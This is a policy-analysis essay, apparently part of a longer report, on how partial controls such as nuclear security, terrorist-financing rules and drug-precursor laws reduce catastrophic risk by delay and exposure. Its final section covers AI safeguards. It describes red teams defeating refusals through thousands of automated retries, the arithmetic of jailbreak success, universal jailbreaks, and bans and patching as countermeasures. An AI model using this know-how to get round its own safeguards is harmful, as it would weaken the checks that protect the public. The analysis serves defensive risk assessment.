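At the beginning of 2025 the world had about 1,240 tonnes of unirradiated highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium, according to IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026). That is vastly more than a bomb needs, but governments know where nearly all of it is. Very few people have a legitimate reason to carry any of it out of a store, so guards can treat every alarm as serious. Customs officers have to find the same material among millions of ordinary loads.

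Guards at a nuclear storage site also protect every possible target, while a radiation monitor at an American port helps only if the attackers choose the United States and come through that port. Halving a plot's chance of success is equally valuable at the storage site or in transit, but it is usually easier at the storage site, where attackers have fewer ways to avoid security.

But a few poorly guarded stores can undermine good security elsewhere, and they may be hard to fix. Foreign governments can refuse help or hide their problems, and insiders may already have access to the material. Material is also vulnerable to theft during legal transport between sites. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) reports that nearly 70 percent of thefts in the past decade happened during authorised transport. Most of the stolen items were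 industrial or medical radioactive sources that couldn't produce a nuclear explosion, and weapons material normally travels under much heavier guard.

Once thieves have taken material, only a search or an undercover operation can recover it. A search is much more likely to succeed if staff at the store notice the loss quickly. Officers who know what is missing and roughly where it was last week can stop and open vehicles on a few roads, instead of relying on a radiation monitor to detect one lorry among thousands.

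## What terrorist financing controls stop and reveal

Controls on terrorist financing have two purposes. The first is to deprive groups of money by making it a crime to fund them, freezing their accounts and requiring banks to report suspicious payments. The second is to find people through payment records. Even when a payment reaches a terrorist, investigators can use its record to learn who sent it, who collected it and where.

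On 24 September 2001, President George W. Bush froze the assets of 27 people and organisations and promised to "starve the terrorists of funding". By 2004 the emphasis had shifted from cutting off terrorists' money to tracking it. Roth, Greenburg and Wille, who studied al-Qaeda's finances for the 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry into the attacks, concluded that cutting off all its money was essentially impossible. They thought tracking the money had worked much better, because it led to operatives and helped to disrupt plots.

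Stopping terrorist funds can conflict with learning from them. Freezing an account keeps the money from being spent, but it also warns the owner and ends the record of who else uses the account. Leaving it open lets investigators keep watching, but this prevents an attack only if somebody acts on what they learn, and the money may pay for one in the meantime. Before 2001 the FBI mostly watched suspected fundraisers in the United States. Its agents learned a lot about them but had little hope of prosecuting or otherwise stopping them.

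### What attacks cost

Most of the estimates below come from a 2004 UN report cited in Limodio's *Terrorism Financing, Recruitment, and Attacks* (2022). The September 11 figure is from Roth and colleagues, and the London figure is from Matthew Levitt and Michael Jacobson's Washington Institute article *Follow the Money* (2008).

| Attack | Estimated cost | Approximate deaths |
|---|---|---|
| US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, 1998 | $50,000 or less | 224 |
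| USS Cole, Yemen, 2000 | $10,000 or less | 17 |
| September 11, 2001 | $400,000–500,000 | 3,000 |
| Bali, 2002 | $50,000 or less | 202 |
| Marriott hotel, Jakarta, 2003 | $30,000 | 12 |
| Istanbul, 2003 | Less than $40,000 | 60 |
| Madrid trains, 2004 | $10,000 | 191 |
| London transport, 2005 | $15,000 | 52 |

Among the cheaper attacks, cost was a poor predictor of deaths. The Madrid bombings cost a third as much as the Jakarta bombing but killed about sixteen times as many people. September 11 was the most expensive attack and by far the deadliest, but it cost only $21,000 to $26,000 per hijacker.

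Running a terrorist organisation costs much more than carrying out one attack. Before September 11, al-Qaeda raised about $30 million a year and gave roughly $20 million of it to the Taliban, who sheltered it in Afghanistan. The September 11 plot cost less than 2 percent of one year's income. If al-Qaeda had funded the plot first, controls would have had to remove more than 98 percent of that income to leave the plot short of money. But the rest of the budget paid for the training camps and safe haven that the hijackers also depended on, so a smaller cut might have weakened the plot indirectly.

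Nobody knows exactly how groups divide their money between attacks and everything else. A widely repeated figure is that al-Qaeda spent 10 percent on operations and 90 percent on maintaining itself. Eckert and Biersteker, in *(Mis)Measuring Success in Countering the Financing of Terrorism*, admit that they used this figure in an earlier book. When they looked for its origin, they found a report with no references, supposedly prepared for the president of the UN Security Council. The UN denied any link to it.

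### Why banks did not notice the hijackers

About $300,000 of the money for the September 11 plot passed through the hijackers' American bank accounts, or about $16,000 for each of the 19 men. It arrived by wire transfer or as cash and traveller's cheques, and some of the men also drew on foreign accounts with bank cards. They spent the money mainly on flying lessons, travel, rent, food and cars.

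The controls of the time targeted drug money and large frauds. A drug organisation has to turn a lot of cash into money it can explain, which produces odd patterns, such as a small shop depositing far more than it could earn. The hijackers received modest sums and spent them as students or visitors might, so their transactions showed no such patterns. Roth and colleagues therefore say that the controls did not fail, because they were never designed to catch transactions of this kind.

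Better software would not have solved the problem. Suppose a program flagged every plotter and only one in 1,000 innocent customers. Among 100 million customers, it would flag the 19 hijackers and 100,000 other people. After the attacks, banks tried and failed to draw up financial profiles of terrorist cells.

Banks are much more useful when investigators already have a name. The September 11 hijackers were not experts in hiding money, and their transactions linked them to one another and to the men who funded them. In the days before the attacks, they sent about $26,000 in unspent funds back to a contact in the United Arab Emirates. The CIA had known about two of the hijackers for more than a year, and the FBI was looking for both by late August 2001. Their bank records might have led investigators to some of the others, although less than three weeks remained before the attacks.

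This is why exposure works better against a network than against one person. Suppose each plotter has a 5 percent chance of being noticed by the police for some unrelated reason, such as a tip from a neighbour. If payments connect all ten members of a cell, finding one can lead to the rest, even if the bank never blocked a payment. The chance of finding at least one is 40 percent (1 − 0.95^10), compared with 5 percent for someone acting alone.

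Levitt and Jacobson give two examples of financial intelligence exposing terrorists. It helped British police stop a 2006 plot to blow up airliners over the Atlantic, and it helped investigators catch Hambali, who planned the Bali bombings. Neither example shows how much the money trail added to informants, phone records and other surveillance. Outsiders also can't judge how typical such cases are, because most of the evidence is classified, as Eckert and Biersteker point out. They quote Levitt as saying that what remains is "trends and anecdotes—most of them classified".

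### How much money did the controls take away?

The US government initially measured its success by the money it had frozen. It reported $112 million frozen worldwide within a year of September 11 and $147 million by January 2005. These totals probably included funds frozen before the attacks and money that governments had since released. At the end of 2007, the United States itself held only $11.3 million connected with al-Qaeda. As a measure of success, frozen money has the same weakness as seized cocaine. The total can rise when officials add new groups to the list, whether or not those groups have less to spend.

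Terrorists' statements give some idea of what the totals leave out. In 2005 al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote to its branch in Iraq asking for about $100,000 because "many of the lines have been cut off". Two years later, al-Qaeda's finance chief claimed in a video that hundreds of volunteers for suicide attacks could not afford equipment. The video was partly an appeal for donations, so he had a reason to exaggerate. Zawahiri's letter is better evidence because he was writing to an ally who could have used the money himself.

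Al-Qaeda was poorer after 2001, but controls were only one possible reason. It had lost its base in Afghanistan, and its 2003 attacks inside Saudi Arabia alienated donors there and prompted the Saudi government to act. Its costs also fell, since it no longer supported the Taliban government. Roth and colleagues thought the controls had significantly reduced its ability to raise and move money, but that it could still pay for attacks. It had switched to cash couriers and informal transfers, which are harder to trace than bank payments.

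Controls on banks have less effect on a group that rules territory. Islamic State taxed the people under its rule, sold oil, robbed banks and collected ransoms. *Mission Accomplished?* (Ferencsik, 2018) cites an estimate that it had $1.9 billion in 2014. Terrorist assets frozen worldwide in 2017 totaled about $60 million.

### Three statistical studies

Ferencsik compared 138 countries that had suffered at least one terrorist attack between late 2004 and 2016. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards for financial controls, had nine recommendations on terrorist financing, and Ferencsik counted how many each country followed. The median country followed two, and 50 followed none.

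Ferencsik initially found that each additional recommendation a country met corresponded to about 20 percent fewer attacks, a result very unlikely to be due to chance. But it depended heavily on Afghanistan, Iraq and Pakistan, which all had wars and very many attacks. Without them, the figure fell to about 10 percent and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.087). Ferencsik also found no link between compliance and the share of attacks that used expensive weapons. In 33 countries that the FATF or its regional partners had assessed twice, improved compliance did not go with fewer attacks either.

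This is weak evidence that the controls fail. If the 10 percent figure were correct, a country that followed all nine recommendations would have about 60 percent fewer attacks than one that followed none, so the study could easily have missed a large benefit. A government that suffers many attacks may also tighten its controls in response, which would make the controls look useless even if they helped. And money raised in one country can pay for an attack in another, so a country's controls may prevent attacks that would have happened elsewhere.

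Davis's *Measuring the Impact of Counter-Terrorism Financing Legislation on Terrorist Activity* uses data on 190 countries, from as early as 1980 to 2018, to compare each country with itself before and after it joined the 1999 UN convention against terrorist financing. This controls for lasting differences between countries, such as geography. In a database that includes domestic terrorism, attacks were 14 percent lower and deaths 25 percent lower after countries joined. In a second database, covering only attacks that cross borders in some way, attacks were 64 percent lower and deaths 49 percent lower.

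Davis says that these results do not prove that the laws caused the decline. Many countries joined the convention soon after September 11, while also tightening airport security, expanding their intelligence services and sharing more information about suspects. Transnational terrorism had also been declining since the early 1990s. Davis's model adjusts for several national characteristics, including autocracy and regulatory quality, but not for worldwide changes from year to year. Its estimate of the convention's effect may therefore include a decline that was already under way.

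Another of Davis's results is hard to explain if the laws work through banks. The 14 percent reduction applies to a country that scores zero for regulatory quality, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. For a country that scores one, the same model implies about 6 percent more attacks after joining, even though such a country should be better at making banks comply. In the transnational data, however, better regulation went with a larger decline, as one would expect.

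Limodio used a religious tax in Pakistan to separate the effect of money from other influences. During Ramadan, Muslims give part of their wealth to charity, a duty called zakat. Pakistan's government collects some of it by taking 2.5 percent of bank deposits above a threshold, set at the value of about 612 grams of silver. When silver is expensive, the threshold rises and fewer people pay the levy. More people then give to charities directly, and a few of those charities pass money to terrorists. The levy applies only to Sunni Muslims, so expensive silver should increase donations in Sunni areas but not elsewhere. Household surveys show this pattern, with donations in Sunni areas rising 6 to 8 percent when the price is well above average ($16 an ounce instead of $9).

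If money mattered, mainly Sunni cities should have had more attacks around Ramadan in years when silver was expensive. Limodio tested this in 1,750 cities over 49 years. In an average month, a city had a 0.75 percent chance of at least one attack. With silver at the higher price, that chance rose by an additional 0.48 percentage points in Sunni cities during the month when Ramadan began and the one after it. The increase was almost entirely in bombings and armed assaults, which need more money than most other attacks, and Sunni groups were responsible for most of it. Attacks did not fall below normal in the following months, so the groups do not seem to have just moved planned attacks earlier.

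Of the three studies, only Limodio's can support a causal claim, because the price of silver in London is unrelated to policing in Karachi. The same test around another religious holiday, when donations do not depend on silver, also found no effect. The results suggest that groups can't easily save money for later or move it to where they need it. The increase in attacks was several times larger in areas where more charities dealt in cash, which leaves fewer records. But areas with more charities overall had fewer attacks during these periods, perhaps because most charities help people. A crackdown on charities in general could therefore do harm.

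However, the study measures what happens when groups get extra money, not when a government takes money away. All of the effect came from years when silver prices were in their top third, and low prices did not reduce attacks. The effect of a given amount of money is also hard to estimate, because nobody knows how much of the donations reached terrorists. An earlier draft, Limodio (2018), put the elasticity of attacks to financing at 0.08, which means that doubling a group's funds would increase attacks by about 6 percent. A summary of the research in ProMarket, a University of Chicago economics blog, puts the increase higher, but still at only 25 percent.

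### Levi's doubts and the move to home-grown terrorism

The criminologist Michael Levi (not the Michael Levi who wrote *On Nuclear Terrorism*) reviewed the history of these controls in *Combating the Financing of Terrorism* (2010). He found that financial intelligence had had little effect that outsiders could detect on either terrorism or criminal convictions. He considered three possible reasons. The controls may have a real effect that can't be measured, because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without them. The theory that taking money away prevents attacks may be wrong. Or the theory may be right, but governments and banks have not put it into practice.

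There is some evidence for each of them. Secrecy and the lack of a good comparison make it hard to measure any effect. Most attacks cost so little that a group can lose most of its income and still afford a bomb, which suggests that the theory is at least incomplete. And if the typical country followed only two of nine recommendations, many governments had hardly tried the policy. Levi concluded that people should expect less from such measures, including those meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

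Brzoska (2011), in *Counter-Terrorist Financing*, was more positive. He judged that the controls had contributed to a decline in transnational terrorism, and that this had probably helped shift terrorism towards "home-grown" attacks, by people who live in the country they attack. Such a shift would be displacement to methods that do not need money from abroad. It was one reason he doubted that further controls were worth their cost, which falls partly on lawful customers and on migrants sending money home. In a separate paper, Brzoska found that official assessments had encouraged the European Union to extend its controls without strong evidence that they worked.

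Davis's figures fit this account, since transnational attacks fell much more than attacks in general. Half of the 75 Islamic State-linked plots against Western countries between 2014 and 2016 involved a single attacker. *Terrorism Financing* (Butnyk, 2025), a summary of an expert discussion in Vienna, also describes a move from centralised groups to small cells and lone attackers. But financial controls were at most one cause of this change. The loss of the Afghan camps, stricter border checks and propaganda urging sympathisers to attack at home would have had the same effect.

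If the controls did cause part of the shift, they probably reduced the harm from each attack, because a lone attacker with a knife usually kills far fewer people than an organised cell with explosives. Exceptions include the London bombings of 2005, whose home-grown attackers seem to have paid for most of the attack themselves, and the Nice attack of 2016, in which one man with a rented lorry killed 86 people. The shift also makes the controls less useful for finding other people involved. Someone who pays for an attack out of wages receives no transfer from abroad, so there may be no payment that leads to anyone else.

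### Frequency, scale and cheap catastrophes

Money seems to limit how often organised groups carry out bombings and armed assaults, though not very tightly. The best evidence comes from one country and concerns the effect of extra money rather than lost money. Money hardly limits attacks that one person can pay for, such as stabbings.

There is less evidence that money limits the scale of attacks. In 1995 an FBI agent pointed out to Ramzi Yousef, who had bombed the World Trade Center two years earlier, that the towers were still standing. He answered that they would not be "if I had enough money and explosives". His bomb had killed six people. The 2001 hijackers, whose plot was funded with several hundred thousand dollars, destroyed both towers, but they also had a different method, years of preparation and an organisation behind them.

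The statistical studies do not settle the question. Ferencsik counted all firearms and explosives as expensive weapons, so the comparison did not separate a home-made bomb from a plot that cost half a million dollars. In Davis's transnational data, attacks fell by more than deaths did, which suggests that the remaining attacks killed more people on average. But Davis separately estimates that deaths per attack declined.

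How much financial controls help against a catastrophic attack depends on what the attack costs. Haphuriwat and colleagues assumed that smuggling in a nuclear bomb would cost $500 million to $1 billion. A group could hardly raise and move that much without contacting many people, so financial controls would have a good chance of blocking or exposing the plot. If an attack on the same scale cost $10,000, cutting a group's income by 90 percent would make almost no difference. An engineered pathogen might one day be that cheap for someone with the right skills. Even now, money may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack. Aum Shinrikyo was reportedly worth hundreds of millions of dollars when its attempt to use anthrax failed.

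A cheap plot would also leave fewer payments to follow, and a bank would learn nothing from a small transfer between relatives. Investigators would need to look at what the plotters bought, whom they asked for help, or perhaps what they asked an AI model. A $2,000 payment doesn't stand out at a bank with millions of customers, but the supplier of a specialised material may have only a few hundred customers for it and can ask a new one what the material is for.

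## When delay reduces risk

If a control delays an attack by two years, the attack may never happen. In that time somebody may build a defence against it, the police may find the plotters, or the plotters may quarrel, run out of money or lose interest. Line (4) of the argument against partial interdiction, that a control only postpones the catastrophe, is true only if none of these things happens.

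Delay reduces risk only under certain conditions. A defence is more likely to be ready before an attack if people are already working on it and would finish at about the same date with or without the control. Investigators are more likely to discover a longer plot if the attackers leave traces during the extra time and somebody is looking for them. Attackers give up or disband if the delay uses up their money, people or patience faster than they can replace them.

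### What a two-year delay is worth

Suppose a new capability carries a 1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe once it spreads, and a defence that ends the risk will be ready in five years. The chance of a catastrophe before then is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9 percent. If a control keeps the capability from spreading for the first two years, three years of exposure remain and the chance falls to 1 − 0.99^3, or 3.0 percent. The control removes almost 40 percent of the risk even though it stops nobody after the second year.

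That result depends heavily on the defence, as the table shows.

| Defence | Risk without the delay | Risk with a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the risk in year five | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Removes 90% of the yearly risk from year five (total over 50 years) | 9.1% | 7.2% |
| Ends the risk five years after the capability spreads, whenever that is | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Never arrives (total over 50 years) | 39.5% | 38.3% |

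If nobody ever builds a defence, the delay removes only two years of exposure. It does not lower the total risk if work on the defence starts only when the capability spreads, which is a realistic worry because governments often pay for a defence only after a threat has frightened them.

A delay removes the largest share of the risk when a defence is close. A two-year delay would remove all of it if the defence were two years away, but only about a fifth if it were ten years away. Safeguards on a closed AI model provide such a delay if they hold until open-weight models catch up.

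The calculation also assumes that people who would have attacked in the first two years don't wait and attack later. If they do, five years' worth of attackers make their attempts in the remaining three years, and the risk goes back up to about 4.9 percent.

### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

American drug enforcement once caused a large, sudden shortage whose duration researchers could measure. In the early 1990s, most illegal methamphetamine in the United States was made from the cold-medicine ingredient ephedrine. Cunningham and Finlay (2012), in *Parental Substance Use and Foster Care*, describe how Congress regulated bulk sales of ephedrine in 1988 but exempted tablets, so traffickers bought those instead. A new law closed that loophole in August 1995. Ephedrine was a good chokepoint because few companies could make it. As late as 2004, nine factories produced most of the world's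 supply of ephedrine and its close substitute pseudoephedrine.

*The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) measured the effects in California. The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 percent, treatment admissions by 35 percent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 percent. Felony arrests for methamphetamine halved, but the paper found no sign of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

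The price returned to its original level within four months. Purity, hospital and treatment admissions, and arrests took longer, but were close to their old levels within eighteen months. Cunningham and Finlay found that the national price took about six months to recover, and they suggest that California's producers adapted faster.

The new law did not cover pseudoephedrine tablets, so producers switched to them. Pseudoephedrine was the source in only 2 percent of the laboratories police seized in 1994, but by 1996 it was the main source in almost half. Controls on pseudoephedrine followed in late 1997. They raised the price less than the earlier law had, but the increase lasted about twelve months. If both sets of controls had begun together, producers would have lost both their main ingredient and its easiest replacement.

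The evidence that the 1995 law caused the shortage is good, because heroin and cocaine prices did not jump at the same time. The law's effect on drug use outside California is less certain. Across the whole country and both sets of controls, Cunningham and Finlay estimated that methamphetamine use fell by only 4.1 percent, based on the number of white users who sought treatment on their own initiative.

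Dobkin and Nicosia thought the crackdown was possibly the Drug Enforcement Administration's greatest success against the supply of a major drug. Shostack's *It's hard to change a market* quotes them attributing the success to the small number of suppliers and doubting that it would be easy to repeat with cocaine or heroin.

That result was hard to repeat even with methamphetamine. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted shop sales of cold medicines. In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) estimated that this cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 percent, but found no rise in price and no change in consumption. Users apparently turned to methamphetamine from elsewhere, including Mexico. *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization* cites government figures showing that the price of a pure gram fell from $152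 in 2007 to $66 in 2015.

Even a short drug shortage helped, because fewer people went to hospital while it lasted. But someone planning a single attack might simply have started eighteen months later. That delay would reduce the risk only if a defence was already being developed, or if looking for another supplier exposed the attacker.

### Longer and larger plots

If investigators have a 5 percent chance of discovering a plot in each month, they will find 26 percent of plots that last six months and 60 percent of those that last eighteen. But delay helps only if the plotters are doing something that others can notice. Police learn nothing if a plotter sits at home for two years until a tool becomes available, but they get several chances to notice him if a control makes him look for a new supplier, recruit a specialist or travel abroad.

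Most terrorist plots take months. In *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, Kaplan (2012) identified 35 jihadist plots against Americans between September 2001 and June 2011. Twenty-eight ended in arrests and seven in attacks or attempted attacks. The average plot lasted about 270 days, and 95 percent lasted between 33 and 750 days. In some, such as a plot against the Fort Dix army base, an informant was working alongside the plotters, so investigators had some influence over how long the plot lasted.

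Checking whether police stop more of the longer plots requires comparing them with shorter ones. *Temporal Sequencing, Incident Sophistication, and Terrorist Outcomes* (2016), published by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, makes this comparison using 504 plots in the United States from 1980 to 2015, although researchers could not establish every detail of each plot. Its table counts partial successes as successes.

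| Feature of the plot | Number of plots | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planning took 0–21 days | 60 | 83% |
| 22–90 days | 47 | 66% |
| 91–120 days | 16 | 38% |
| More than 120 days | 139 | 60% |
| 0–2 known preparatory acts | 147 | 68% |
| 3–5 | 64 | 61% |
| 6–10 | 50 | 54% |
| More than 10 | 81 | 23% |
| One participant | 205 | 50% |
| Two or three | 132 | 61% |
| Four or more | 138 | 73% |

Very short plots succeeded more often, but there is no clear trend after the first three months. The low rate for plots of 91 to 120 days comes from only sixteen cases, and plots longer than 90 days succeeded 57 percent of the time overall.

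The number of preparatory acts, such as meetings and weapons purchases, mattered more than the number of days. That fits the idea that plotters expose themselves by what they do. However, the count includes only acts that investigators discovered. Police who watch a group for months before arresting its members will record many more meetings than police who arrive after an explosion, so foiled plots may seem to have involved more preparatory acts than successful ones even if they didn't.

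Larger groups succeeded more often, even though each extra member is another person who might talk. START suggests that members can divide the preparations, so each does less to attract attention. This explanation would work best if large and small groups needed about the same number of preparatory acts, but related figures from IUPUI, the Indianapolis university where one of the researchers worked, suggest that they don't. About half of the incidents planned by four or more people involved at least six such acts, while about half of those planned by one person involved no more than two. Larger groups may instead be more competent. The mix of attacks may also matter, because the data include 126 plots by environmental extremists, who have mostly damaged property.

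We therefore shouldn't count on a plot failing because it needs many people. Police have a better chance of stopping a plot that needs many separate steps. Building a nuclear or biological weapon would take far more than ten steps, although hardly any of the plots in these data were attempts to build one.

The University of Oslo's *Foiled plots* finds that security services stopped most of the failed jihadist plots in Europe, but some failed because the plotters made mistakes or changed their minds. Nobody has a good count of the plotters who gave up. Kaplan left out plots that fizzled, and many such plots probably never came to anyone's attention.

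### Aum Shinrikyo's lost years

Aum Shinrikyo had the money to survive years of failure. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, describes its biological weapons programme as the most extensive uncovered outside a government. The cult began this work around 1990, and none of its biological attacks is known to have killed anyone. Bleek concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade it. Michael Levi (*On Nuclear Terrorism*) thought that many groups dislike failure enough to be deterred by a moderate chance of it, but Aum evidently did not.

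Aum turned to chemical weapons instead. Richard Danzig, who led the research for CNAS's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), thinks biological work requires more hands-on experience than chemical work, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). His research drew on interviews with cult members, some of them on death row. On 20 March 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (1999).

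The five years before the subway attack gave the police time to notice the threat, though they produced no defence because hardly anyone outside the cult knew there was something to defend against. On 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported that investigators had found traces of sarin near the cult's compound. This exposure led the cult to destroy most of its stock. When it later expected a police raid, it hurriedly made a new batch for the subway attack. The police did not move quickly enough to prevent the attack, but the poor quality of the new batch probably kept the number of deaths down.

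The difficulty of biological weapons also mattered more than the subway attack might suggest. The cult had still not overcome it when it attacked with a different weapon. The police then arrested the cult's leaders, and the biological programme ended. If that programme had succeeded in 1993, many more people might have died. This is one case, and a better-run group might not have lost so much time.

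### Delays to state nuclear programmes

A government can keep a weapons programme going for decades, so delay has to last much longer to make a difference. Hymans (2012) found that successful nuclear weapons projects took about seven years on average if launched before 1970 and about 17 if launched later. All the earlier projects succeeded, but only three of the ten launched later had done so by the early 2010s.

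The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and led to export controls and inspections. Hymans calls these the most credible of the usual explanations for the slowdown, but does not find them convincing. An average of three successes is also weak evidence. Several of the later projects were run by governments that managed their scientists badly, so those projects might have been slow even without any controls.

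In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues against relying on technology controls. Kemp concludes from the history of twenty countries that the basic gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, is within reach of nearly all states without foreign help or controlled goods. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports Kemp's finding that fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges with very modest resources. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that Libya's own institutions, and possibly Iraq's, had held them back, but accepted that barriers to technology can make such institutional problems worse.

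Even if Kemp is right that controls can't stop a determined state, they may still slow it down. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes an early American study that found a relatively undeveloped country could build a centrifuge plant in secret, but would need help from abroad to do so quickly. Denying that help could therefore delay a programme by years, even if it never prevented a bomb.

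Iraq's centrifuge programme provides evidence both for and against partial interdiction. Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* reports that Iraq started work on centrifuges in 1987 and made little progress until several German engineers helped. It tested a machine shortly before the Gulf War began in January 1991. At a Wilson Center event, David Albright, who had worked with the international inspectors in Iraq, said that only the war had exposed the centrifuge programme. Export controls had not blocked or exposed the foreign help. But the time Iraq had lost mattered, because it still had no bomb when the war began.

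The best-known supply network belonged to A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who stole centrifuge plans from a European company, used them to build Pakistan's enrichment plant, and later sold parts and plans to other countries. European controls failed to stop Pakistan from getting the bomb, but Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that the stolen technology slowed the countries that used it. The plans were incomplete, the design was complicated, and the buyers lacked people who understood it. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan needed six years to complete its centrifuge design, compared with an average of two years for countries that developed simpler machines themselves. The comparison is rough because the machines and the countries' industries were different.

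If Montgomery is right, the network's customers would have been slow even if nobody had interfered. Breaking it up was useful mainly because of what it exposed. The customers used the same parts, which intelligence agencies could track. By 2000 American and British agencies knew that Khan was supplying Libya, and in 2003 they followed a shipment from the factory and had the ship intercepted. Libya agreed to abandon its programme that December. Fear of exposure had already deterred Iraq, which turned down an offer from Khan because it suspected a sting.

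Libya may have been unusually easy to persuade to give up its nuclear programme. Montgomery suggests that its government wanted the programme partly as something to bargain with. North Korea chose a better centrifuge design than Libya or Iran had, and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Its first bomb test, in 2006, used plutonium, which does not require centrifuges, so even shutting down Khan's network completely would not have prevented that test.

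## Refusal training and blocking filters in AI models

Controls on centrifuge parts may have set some governments back by years. The safeguards on an AI model also work mainly by delaying attackers, though usually for much less time. Someone whose dangerous request is refused can still rephrase it, open another account or try another company's model. The benefit of these safeguards therefore depends on how long they take to get around and how much time attackers are willing to spend.

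### Refusals, filters, bans and patches

A model with refusal training will still misjudge some disguised requests, and a refusal alone has no further consequences for the user. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a test at the UK government's AI Security Institute, whose red team attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. When a system refused a dangerous request, the team used a program to send it thousands more, and it eventually gave a detailed answer.

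Better refusal training helps less than one might expect if attackers can retry freely. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that used jailbreaks to seek help with cyberattacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. If an attacker could keep finding new jailbreaks as good as those in the tests, at least one of ten tries would succeed 99.5 percent of the time against Sol and 59 percent of the time against Astra. With thirty tries, the figure for Astra would rise to 93 percent.

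Blocking filters add barriers beyond the model's own refusals. If the model, a request filter and an answer filter each let through one disguised request in ten, and their errors were independent, one in a thousand would get past all three. But someone who could try a thousand times without penalty would still have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Account bans limit how many times an attacker can try. If the company bans an account after fifty blocked requests, an attacker with one account has only a 5 percent chance of getting past those three barriers, and would need about fourteen accounts for an even chance. The imaginary developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case checks users' identities, which makes extra accounts harder to get. It suspends an account that keeps making suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account, and it can report the worst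 cases to the police.

Patching limits how long a successful jailbreak stays useful. The same developer collects jailbreaks from its filters' records and from the internet, and pays people who report new ones. It buys them on black markets if the price falls to what a novice attacker might pay. Every 24 hours, it retrains the model and the filters to resist the jailbreaks it has found.

OpenAI combines filters with searches of past conversations for misuse, and it makes the model more cautious with accounts it considers higher-risk. For those users, a suspicious request can make the next one less likely to succeed. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra also describes retesting the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, so that old weaknesses don't return in a new model.

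A universal jailbreak, a single technique that works for many kinds of request, can also get past all of these barriers, so an attacker who has one no longer needs to be lucky with each question. The company then has to notice the jailbreak and patch it.

### From lost time to risk

Clymer and colleagues built a model to convert the time that attackers lose into a reduction in risk. It covers only novices, whom they define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The expected damage in a year is

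R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the expected damage from a success. The function f(t) describes attackers' patience, meaning how many of them would spend time t on an attempt, and p(t) is the chance of success after that time. The integral averages this chance over all attackers.

The calculation needs three versions of p(t): one with no AI model available, one with an unrestricted model, and one with a safeguarded model. The risk that the safeguarded model adds is R with that model minus R with no AI model. Clymer and colleagues call this difference the uplift, so they use the word for expected damage rather than one attacker's chance of success.

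Suppose an attacker with an unrestricted model would make Q requests a month. A project that needs r requests then takes r/Q months. If getting round the safeguards for all those requests takes another E(r) months, the attacker reaches the same chance of success later:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unrestricted(r/Q)

The paper's equation for the risk without AI appears to contain a misprint. It uses the success curve for the unrestricted model, but the definitions just above it make clear that it should use the curve without AI. As written, the equation would make the uplift negative whenever safeguards worked at all.

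The developer estimates E(r) by paying a red team to get answers to a set of dangerous requests and recording how long they take. The testers should be more skilled than typical novices, so that their times are, if anything, too short. During the main test, the developer adds time to a tester's score for each ban the tester would have received, because real bans would leave testers less time to look for jailbreaks. The developer runs a separate test to estimate how long it takes to get a new account.

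Experts have to supply most of the other numbers. Clymer and colleagues call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally better than no model.

### A worked example

The table uses invented numbers. Attackers give one, three or twelve months to an attempt, and getting round the safeguards takes two months.

| Time given | Share of attackers | Success with an unrestricted model | Success with safeguards |
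|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 3 months | 25% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 5% | 5% | 4.2% |
| Average | | 0.64% | 0.26% |

The least patient attackers run out of time before they get any help. Those with three months have one month of assisted work left. Those with twelve months have ten left and a 4.2 percent chance of success. With five attempts a year and 100,000 deaths from each success, the safeguards' interdiction rate of 59 percent would reduce expected deaths from 3,200 a year to 1,300.

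About four-fifths of the remaining risk comes from the 5 percent of attackers willing to spend a year. The safeguards barely affect these people, so the interdiction rate depends heavily on their share of attackers. If they made up 10 percent, with correspondingly fewer attackers in the one-month group, the rate would fall to 47 percent.

Some attackers might also succeed without AI. If their chances were 0.02, 0.1 and 1 percent for the three lengths of time, the average risk without any model would be about 0.09 percent. Attackers with one month would then work without the model instead of trying to get past its safeguards. The added risk from the model would fall by about two-thirds, from 0.55 percentage points to about 0.19.

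The reduction in risk depends most on how long it takes to get around the safeguards. If it took one day instead of two months, and the chance of success rose at a steady rate between the figures in the table, the average risk would fall by only about 1 percent.

### Testing the assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions. They accept that some are false, but say that a developer can choose inputs so that any error from each assumption overstates the risk.

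1. Novices can succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on the attempt.
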